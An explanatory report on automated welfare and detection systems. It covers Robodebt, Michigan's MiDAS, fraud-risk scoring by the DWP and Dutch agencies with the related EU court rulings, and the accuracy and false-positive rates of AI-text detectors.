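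The Robodebt settlement requires some victims to prove their loss but not others. Someone who paid towards an unlawful debt, and turned out to have owed less than the government took, can receive A$1,750 without producing evidence. Someone who never paid must show that the demand caused a loss before receiving A$1,000. People who want more can ask for an individual assessment and send in evidence. One person objected that this asks victims to prove harm from a period when they could not afford to see a doctor and had no means of keeping records. Justice Beach thought the requirement proportionate because it keeps money from going to unfounded claims.

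People who replied to a robodebt letter with payslips get nothing if the department then used those payslips to calculate their debt, because that debt did not rely on averaging.

People also had to register. About 125,000 did, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the agency will not consider anyone who missed the final date in May 2026. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. A deadline is hard to avoid when thousands of claims share a limited fund, but this one partly affects the same people who missed the original letters because they had moved or no longer checked their accounts.

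Few individuals have faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It made no corruption finding against Morrison or the other three.

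It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key statements people made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Those rules are sound for criminal cases, but a welfare recipient who truthfully confirmed her annual earnings on the department's website had no comparable protection, and the department used her answer to raise the debt.

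### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Robodebt at least began with a figure an employer had reported, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

The agency began developing software with private contractors in 2011 and opened MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to claimants in October 2013. It wanted to automate as many decisions as it could, according to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). When the software flagged a claim as suspicious, it generated a questionnaire, then applied a logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules, to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud. It could also send the notice and start collecting the money. Staff could take over any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but they followed the same rules as the software.

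According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one question asked claimants, yes or no, whether they had deliberately lied to get benefits. The court noted that the notice did not give the reason for the agency's suspicion. A claimant could answer no, but she could not address a discrepancy that nobody had described to her. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding.

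The agency was reviewing claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long ago. Some went to online accounts their owners no longer used, and the system failed to send others at all. The logic tree still required a finding of fraud whenever no reply arrived.

A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are less likely to reply than innocent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 flagged claimants committed fraud, and that 40% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent answer a questionnaire that reaches them. If it reaches everyone, 60 guilty people and 180 innocent ones don't reply, so only a quarter of those who don't reply are guilty. If it reaches nobody, none of the 1,000 reply and 10% of them are guilty, the same proportion as before it was sent.

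According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the agency immediately ended people's right to benefits and imposed heavy financial penalties, even on some who had never received any benefits. Most people learned of the decision only after the time to appeal had run out, and the agency did not answer their calls. It took money from their wages and federal tax refunds without giving them a chance to contest the finding.

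Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud, which means about 20,500 people in that group were wrongly accused. The agency would have made far fewer errors in these cases if it had cleared everyone without reading the files.

Two sets of lawsuits followed. In one, *Cahoo*, claimants sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. The appeals court ruled in 2019 that they had adequately alleged a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and that the officials' legal immunity did not block the claim at that stage. The contractors had argued in the trial court that the claimants' own cases might not have been fully automated. The trial court let the claims proceed anyway, because anyone applying the logic tree would have had to find fraud when no reply came. It later refused to let the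 claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected.

The other case, brought by Grant Bauserman and two others in the state's own courts, had wider consequences. The state argued that it could not be made to pay damages for violating its own constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), and the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that people can now sue the state for money in most cases where its officers violate their constitutional rights. Without that ruling, many wrongly accused people could have expected a refund at most.

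### Would notice and a hearing have been enough?

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron had warned about such systems in a 2008 article, *Technological Due Process*. Under American law, she argued, an agency that makes a general rule must usually publish it and invite comments, and an agency that decides an individual's case must usually tell the person why and hear her side. Automated systems weaken both protections. Programmers change a rule when they translate it into code, without any public process, and the code then applies the changed rule to individuals who may never learn the reason. In Colorado, programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied health coverage to patients with breast cancer based on income limits that no law authorised.

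For individual cases, Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail showing which rules and facts led to a decision, so that a notice could give real reasons. She wanted hearing officers to learn that computers make mistakes and to explain in detail any time they relied on one. For the rules, she wanted agencies to release their source code, test the software and let the public comment, and she argued against automating decisions that call for discretion.

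Citron also addressed cost. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what they stand to lose, the risk of a mistake and the expense of extra safeguards. Having an expert examine the software for one claimant looks far too expensive compared with that claimant's benefits. Citron pointed out that the same examination could correct the error for everyone the software affects, so courts should count those savings too.

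Her remedies would probably have prevented most of the harm in Michigan. Fraud requires intent, and the agency usually had no evidence of it beyond a mismatch in its data and a missing reply. A notice that stated the mismatch would have let people explain it, and a hearing before the agency took any money would have forced it to present its evidence of intent. The remedies would not have helped people the notice still did not reach, unless the agency also dropped the rule that silence proves fraud. A hearing officer who applied that rule would have confirmed the computer's finding whenever the accused person did not appear.

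Robodebt is the harder test for Citron's proposal, because people who reached the tribunal did get a hearing, often before a member who understood exactly what was wrong. They won, and the scheme still went on for more than two years. Better letters would have helped some people find their payslips, but not people whose employers had closed. Averaging is simple division, and critics were explaining the flaw publicly by early 2017, so secret code was not the obstacle.

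The other half of Citron's argument fits Robodebt better. Averaging changed the rule for calculating benefits, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that the law might not allow it. If officials had been required to publish and defend the change, they would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the terms on which people had been paid. They avoided this by leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and falsely stating that how the government assessed income would not change. A duty to publish therefore depends on officials admitting that they have changed a rule.

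The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that would strengthen the kind of hearing Citron wanted. It asked the government to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and to publish first-tier tribunal decisions that raise important legal points. It also asked the welfare agency to bring those decisions to senior officials' attention, and to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it unless a law expressly allows otherwise. These measures would make it much harder for a department to keep losing the same argument without the public finding out.

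They still rely on somebody disputing the first debt. Most people in the pilots did not make contact, and the protection that mattered for them was the old requirement that an officer obtain evidence before the department demanded money. Meeting that requirement takes staff time on every file, and the projected savings depended on removing it.

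## Fraud-risk scores: being singled out to account for yourself

A fraud-risk score is a program's estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong. Robodebt had faults, but its notices stated a specific debt, which a claimant with the right payslips could disprove. If a claimant's risk score is 0.83, that means only that claims like hers have often been wrong. She can't disprove the score, even if every figure she declared was correct, because it isn't a statement about anything she did. The agency may still ask her to prove her rent, savings and childcare, and withhold her money while she looks for the documents.

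### From a score to a demand for papers

Most of these scores come from a program trained on thousands of previously investigated claims, each marked as correct or incorrect. The program adjusts its weights until the incorrect claims tend to score higher, then scores new ones. Some agencies set a threshold and check every claim above it. Others check as many of the highest-scoring claims as their investigators can handle, say 1,000 a year. If fraud halved, such an agency would still open 1,000 files, and more of them would belong to honest people.

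In a lawsuit, the accuser must present some evidence before the other side has to respond. Benefit agencies can demand answers without doing so, because claimants generally have to answer questions about their claim as a condition of being paid. A person with a high fraud-risk score therefore bears the burden of producing evidence before anyone has alleged a fact against them.

Most people singled out for review have done nothing wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a claimant has two weeks to send in the evidence DWP asks for, and an agent then interviews her by telephone. DWP may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline.

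DWP reviewed about 1.15 million claims this way up to March 2025. In 2024–25 it found 20% of the reviewed claims incorrect, so four out of five people had sent in papers to prove that nothing was wrong. Its annual random sample of claims found errors in 24%. The sample counts errors as small as 10p, which makes the comparison unfair to the reviews, but it still gives little evidence that the targeting works. DWP has so far used simple rules to choose these cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing an AI model to choose them.

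### How old investigations shape new scores

A model trained on past investigations learns only from the people investigators chose to check. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claimants in each are overpaid. The agency has checked 1,000 people in the first neighbourhood and found 50 overpayments, and has checked 200 in the second and found 10. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will rate the first neighbourhood five times as risky, although the overpayment rate is the same in both. The agency then sends more investigators to the first neighbourhood, and the gap in the ratings widens.

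Training only on checked claims removes this error, because the fraud rate among them is 5% in both places, but the data will still reflect how investigators chose and judged their cases. If they visited the second neighbourhood only after a strong tip, its few files will contain a lot of fraud. If they record missing paperwork as a fault, people who struggle with official letters will look dishonest in the data. The best remedy is to check some claims at random and train on those results as well.

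### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on what they expect to spend. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office, which ran the scheme, used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which has nothing to do with what a parent pays for childcare. The officials did not know why the model had picked a file, so they couldn't tell the parent what she needed to explain.

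The office could stop a parent's childcare allowance and ask her for contracts, invoices and bank statements showing that she had paid her own share of the cost. If a childminder charged €10,000 for the year and the allowance covered €8,000, the parent owed the remaining €2,000. If she could document only €1,900 of that, the office could reclaim the entire €8,000, not just the missing €100. The office maintained that the statute required this, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019.

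Some parents also received a label of "intent or gross negligence". It barred them from a repayment plan suited to their income, so they had to repay large debts much faster than they could afford. The label worked as a finding of bad faith, although a parent could receive it even if no court had considered her intentions.

Parents of foreign descent were more likely than other parents to be classified as high risk and to be given the intent label. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. For the risk classification, the ratio for people of foreign descent was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. For the intent label, it was 6.99 and 5.08. If 2% of other parents were in the high-risk group, a ratio of 8.39 would put about 15% of parents of foreign descent there. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded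 in 2022 that the statistics justified a presumption of discrimination. Parents who had spent years having to prove their innocence could now use group statistics to require the benefits office to rebut that presumption in individual cases.

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By the end of 2025, officials had assessed all the applications for compensation, more than 69,000 in total, according to a report to the Dutch parliament. Every parent they recognised as a victim received at least €30,000 without having to prove a loss, and the average was €40,400. Parents who lost more have to apply for additional damages. The government told parliament that 286 did so between 1 April and 1 June 2026, after the deadline. Officials weigh the interests involved before they accept or reject a late application. In March 2026 the government expected the whole recovery operation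 to cost no more than €11.6 billion.

The risk model was only part of the cause. A separate anti-fraud team targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their customers, and its odds ratio for 2014 was 16.10, about twice the model's. If the office had accepted reasonable proof and reclaimed only what was missing, most parents picked by the model would have spent an afternoon with their files. The model made it far more likely that a parent with a foreign passport would be held to a rule that almost any family with imperfect records would have failed to meet.

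### SyRI: a court rules on the risk report itself

While the benefits office was scoring parents, Dutch agencies could also use SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined government records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, and reported people who seemed worth investigating. Civil society groups sued, and the court ruled in *The Hague District Court's SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life.

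The state argued that a SyRI risk report had no legal consequences because it only prompted officials to look into a case. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but thought a report still significantly affected the person's private life. It objected mainly to the system's secrecy. The state would not disclose the model or its risk indicators, and people were not automatically told that there was a report on them, so neither they nor the court could check whether the selection was justified. The claimants won without showing that SyRI had wrongly flagged anybody, which would have been nearly impossible for outsiders to show.

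Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. But the judgment struck down only one law and did not end other kinds of profiling. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May a state commission on discrimination was still urging the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud.

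### What DWP's own test found

New Universal Credit claimants wait weeks for their first payment, and many ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. Since 2022 a trained model has scored the requests. If a score is above the threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request.

The design avoids some of the Dutch mistakes. Caseworkers do not see the score or learn that the file was selected by a model, and they also receive some low-scoring requests, so a referral alone gives them no reason to be suspicious. Reviewing the low-scoring requests also uncovers fraud that the model misses.

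DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July, reports a test covering the previous financial year. For each group of claimants, DWP measured how often the model referred them for review and how often the caseworker then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. It divided both figures by those for a comparison group, so 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
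|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The clearest fault concerns people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet those referrals were little more than half as likely to be correct. Among all claimants in the older group, the share who were wrongly referred must therefore have been more than 2.8 times as high. (The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but very few of them can claim Universal Credit, and DWP warns against relying on it.)

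The result for nationality is harder to interpret. The National Audit Office describes non-UK nationals as over-referred, because they were referred more often but their referrals were not correct more often. But if a threshold selects requests of similar risk, about the same share of referrals should prove correct in every group, and the ratio of 0.97 is very close to equal. On this reading, the model referred more non-UK nationals because caseworkers refused more of their requests. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a fake request may resemble an honest one from a foreign claimant. Whatever the explanation, honest foreign claimants were more than twice as likely to have to find extra evidence.

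The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But other data can stand in for nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such data a proxy and gives the postcode as an example.

DWP rated the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. It checked whether the two ratios were on the same side of 1 but ignored how far they were from it. A referral of a couple was about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person, a worse result than the model's for 55-to-65-year-olds.

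The test also depends on what counts as a correct referral. If a caseworker refuses an advance because the claimant couldn't find her tenancy agreement, the referral counts as correct, just as it would if she had committed fraud. DWP feeds these outcomes back into the model, so a claimant who fails to produce evidence can raise the scores of later claimants like her.

DWP found that the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud. The assessment does not give the share of referrals that were correct, but DWP estimated that fraud and error took up to £60 million of the £0.8 billion, or 7.5%. If a similar share of requests was fraudulent, at most about 22% of the model's referrals would have been correct, and at least about 78% of the people it referred would have had a legitimate request.

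The model's returns have been small. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that these rejections amount to under 0.2% of applications. DWP credits its other controls with most of the fall in advances fraud and has promised to retrain the model.

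In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how many of those referrals DWP had upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is correct if a caseworker's review does not count as an investigation, but the claimant has to find the documents either way.

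### Rotterdam, Amsterdam and elsewhere

DWP at least ran a test. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

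Rotterdam's model scored roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and the city used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. Rotterdam later gave reporters the model, a rare degree of openness. They could change one characteristic of an invented person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. The score rose for women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch.

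This experiment shows how the model scored people, but only random checks could establish whether the groups it scored highly had more errors in their claims. The consequences of a high score are better documented. Some people only had to send in bank statements, but Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

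Amsterdam tried to build a fairer fraud-risk model. It left out nationality, found that the first version still wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, and reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live trial in 2023, the model was biased in a different way, wrongly flagging more Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the project.

In Denmark, a model called "Model Abroad" uses nationality to look for people who have moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases the model opened involved no fraud, a positive predictive value of 10%. That may be a reasonable basis for a quick look at a file, but it is a poor basis for anything that costs the person money.

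### The agencies' defence

Agencies argue that they have to check somebody, and that random checks would bother more honest people. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent and a model finds fraud at 2.9 times the random rate, so 14.5% of its referrals are correct. By checking 1,000 referrals, the agency would find 145 frauds and bother 855 honest claimants. To find as many through random checks, it would have to check 2,900 people, of whom 2,755 would be honest.

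But this assumes that an agency without a model would keep checking at random until it had caught as many people. DWP randomly checks only about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of the total, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. The realistic alternative to a score is often fewer checks, or checks that start from some evidence, such as a mismatch with an employer's records. Random selection also gives everyone the same chance, about one in 2,000, of having to dig out a tenancy agreement, while a score tends to pick the same person again next year because her circumstances haven't changed.

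The other defence is that staff make every decision. This defence is fairly strong for advances, because the median delay for people whom the model flagged and a caseworker approved was one day. It is weaker when the agency stops payments before reviewing the case. In *Risky business*, Stevens describes Universal Credit claimants whose payments DWP suspended for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk, 29 of them in one MP's constituency. Dutch officials also reviewed their model's selections by hand. Even a reviewer who catches every mistake does so after the claimant has been asked for evidence, and a suspended payment may be the worst part for someone with no savings.

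### When a score counts as a decision

EU law has started to treat some scores as decisions in their own right. A bank refused a German customer a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave the customer a poor score. SCHUFA told the customer the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision.

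The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the bureau would have the information but make no decision, and the bank would make the decision without being able to explain the score.

In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show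 it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

That kind of explanation would have exposed the Dutch model quickly. A parent who learned that her score would have been lower with a Dutch passport would have had grounds to challenge it. Agencies object that explanations help fraudsters, and DWP withheld 17 fields of its public record on the advances model for this reason. The objection is reasonable for details like thresholds, since a fraudster could adjust his claim to stay just below one. It is much weaker for nationality or age, which a claimant can't change, though a fraudster can lie about them.

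Benefit claimants may still find the rulings hard to use. The GDPR allows governments to restrict these rights by law to protect tax and social security systems. An agency can also argue that a caseworker who never sees the score cannot draw strongly on it. The better reply is that the score alone triggers the pause in payment and the demand for documents. But the SCHUFA judgment concerned a refused loan and did not settle whether a demand for evidence is serious enough for these rights to apply. The rulings also do not bind British courts.

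The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk AI system. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The person affected can ask the authority what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but that year the EU agreed to postpone the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so claimants may get little use out of the right before then. Even after that date, an agency that uses a model only to choose whom to check can argue that it based its decision on the claimant's documents, not the score.

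## AI-text detectors: how they work and how often they err

An AI-text detector estimates from an essay's words alone whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote it. A fraud-risk model at least draws on facts about a claimant, such as her age or savings. The best detectors now almost never flag text written entirely by humans, a large improvement on 2023, when seven detectors in a well-known test wrongly flagged most of the essays by foreign students. Other detectors still do badly, and even a good one gives the student almost nothing to check.

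### Predictable words and trained classifiers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and choosing among the likelier ones. One method of detection runs a finished essay through a language model and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p₁* to *pₙ*, then:

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

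A text's perplexity is 5 if the model gave every word a one-in-five chance, and 50 if it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable words. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies within a text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures.

But people also write predictably. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points to second-language writers with a narrower vocabulary and to technical fields with standard phrasing.

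The other method trains a program called a classifier to tell human texts from machine ones, much as agencies train fraud-risk models on old investigations. The training labels are more reliable than a benefits agency's, because developers can generate the machine texts themselves and use human texts written before chatbots existed. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Pangram's developers also repeatedly look for human texts that the classifier mistakes for machine ones and train it on those.

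A classifier can be simple. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detection in Kazakh, describes one that uses 23 surface statistics, such as how much sentence length varies and how often digits appear. It flagged 79% of the machine text and 2.2% of the human text.

### What the percentage means

Schnell lists several things a detector's label of "98% AI-generated" on a biology essay could mean, including the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of the text that looks AI-written, and a raw score rescaled to look like a probability.

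Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already use, reports an estimate of how much of a document AI wrote. A score of 40% on a ten-page essay means that the software attributes about four pages to AI, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Canvas*, a help page for instructors at UW-Superior, an American university, states that a higher score makes it more likely that AI generated or manipulated the submission.

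According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each a probability score, and then labels the whole text. Even a well-founded probability would depend on how common AI use is among the essays checked (the base-rate problem).

### Where to set the threshold

To turn a score into an accusation, someone has to choose a threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, measured this trade-off for thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.1, Pangram flagged 0.1% of human passages and missed 0.45% of those written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At 0.9, it flagged no human passages and missed 1.6% of the GPT-4.1 passages. Originality.ai's false positive rate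 fell by a similar amount, from 0.27% to 0.11%, but its miss rate on text by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose much more, from 30% to 42%.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first decide what false positive rate it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to meet it and see how much AI text gets through. Capping Pangram's rate at 0.5% had almost no effect on how much AI text it caught. In the Kazakh study, the trade-off was much worse for "zero-shot" detectors, which use a language model's probabilities without training on labelled examples. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, they stayed close to that rate on new human texts but missed much of the machine text.

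After teachers complained about false positives, Turnitin raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 and began marking scores below 20% with an asterisk, according to the company. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin*, a guide for teaching staff, says that since July 2024 the report has shown only the asterisk for those documents, with no highlighted text.

### Ninety-one essays in 2023

The most cited evidence against detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All seven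 flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, so Liang and colleagues suspected that plain vocabulary had caused the flags. When they used ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average rate of flags fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is weaker evidence of bias, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and flagging them was not clearly a mistake.

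Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Schnell also cites a later study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. Those detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. Detectors can therefore avoid this bias, but developers have to test for it on the kinds of writing and writers the detector will be used on.

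The 61% figure is out of date for leading commercial detectors in English, but not for every tool a school might download. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* tested free detectors on Kazakh, a language for which few schools have better tools. One detector flagged 81% of human-written passages as AI-generated and tended to rate human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. Another flagged a third of the student reports and essays.

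### Newer tests on human writing

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write matching ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. An older open-source detector based on RoBERTa flagged 95%. Very short texts were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words and GPTZero flagged 3.3%, even with thresholds chosen to suit the test.

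Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested 306 academic abstracts from 2013–15 and also found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero. A detector they built on GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 47% of the same abstracts. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay should expect poor results.

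| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | Originality.ai 0.1%, RoBERTa 95% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | Originality.ai 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | GPT-5 Nano 47% |

If a test on *n* independent texts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. For 495 passages, that is 0.6%. But Epoch AI took five passages from each author, and if a detector tends to misjudge the same people, it is more cautious to count the 99 authors instead, which gives 3%. The 1,992 passages in the Chicago study are also too few to confirm the strictest cap tested there, one false accusation in 10,000.

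None of the three tests used student essays or examined second-language writers as a group. The evidence on students is thinner but consistent with those results. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on 278 responses his students wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it rated every one as human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release.

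Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, puts the software's false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it attributes at least 20% of the text to AI (*Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*). THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company checked this on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. That sample is far larger than any of the others and consists of the relevant kind of writing. But "below 1%" is only an upper limit, and 0.9% and 0.01% would have very different consequences for a university. Vanderbilt University multiplied 1% by the 75,000 papers it had submitted in a year and got 750 false accusations, according to Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (2026). That figure is a maximum, because it assumes that every paper was honest and that the rate was the full 1%.

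Turnitin also gives a sentence-level false positive rate of about 4%. Despite the name, this is the share of highlighted sentences that a person wrote, across all documents, including those AI wrote. It doesn't apply to a student who wrote her whole essay herself, because every highlighted sentence in it is a mistake.

### Edited text and "humanizers"

These tests compare purely human writing with purely machine writing, but many students produce something in between. Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to refine the abstracts, without giving it the papers they came from. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this refining as a stand-in for the help that many universities allow, but it is a loose match, because their prompt told Gemini to rewrite the prose and make it sound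 more human. A student who uses AI only to correct her grammar might be flagged less often.

Whether a detector's flag is a false positive depends on the university's rule about AI help. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) compares several definitions of AI-generated text and finds that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some of them. A university that allows AI polishing but punishes AI drafting needs to know how an essay was written, which the detector was not built to determine.

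Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer", or program that rewrites text to get it past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the rewritten abstracts. In the Chicago study, Pangram had remained mostly reliable against a different humanizer, StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed around half the passages or more. A detector that works against one humanizer may therefore fail against another. Epoch AI used no humanizer, but showed a model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

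A determined cheat can therefore escape while a student who openly polished her own draft gets flagged. Evasion also makes a flag weaker evidence against everyone else, because when a detector catches fewer guilty students, honest ones make up a larger share of those it flags.

Karr and colleagues also warn universities to expect more flags outside the sciences. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry ones. But it flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013–15, so greater AI use among theologians is a more likely explanation for the gap than false positives.

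### Must a useful detector make false accusations?

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that better engineering cannot eliminate false accusations. Earlier theory compared one known human style with one known machine style, but a university has thousands of students whose individual styles the assessor doesn't know, and some may write very much like AI.

The argument uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any single outcome. Being flagged is one such outcome. Suppose the distance between a student's writing and AI writing is at most *δ*, and a detector flags a share *β* of AI essays. It must then flag at least *β* − *δ* of that student's honest essays, since otherwise the gap between the two sources would exceed *δ*. If a share *π* of students write that much like AI, then across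 the whole university:

average false positive rate ≥ *π* × (*β* − *δ*)

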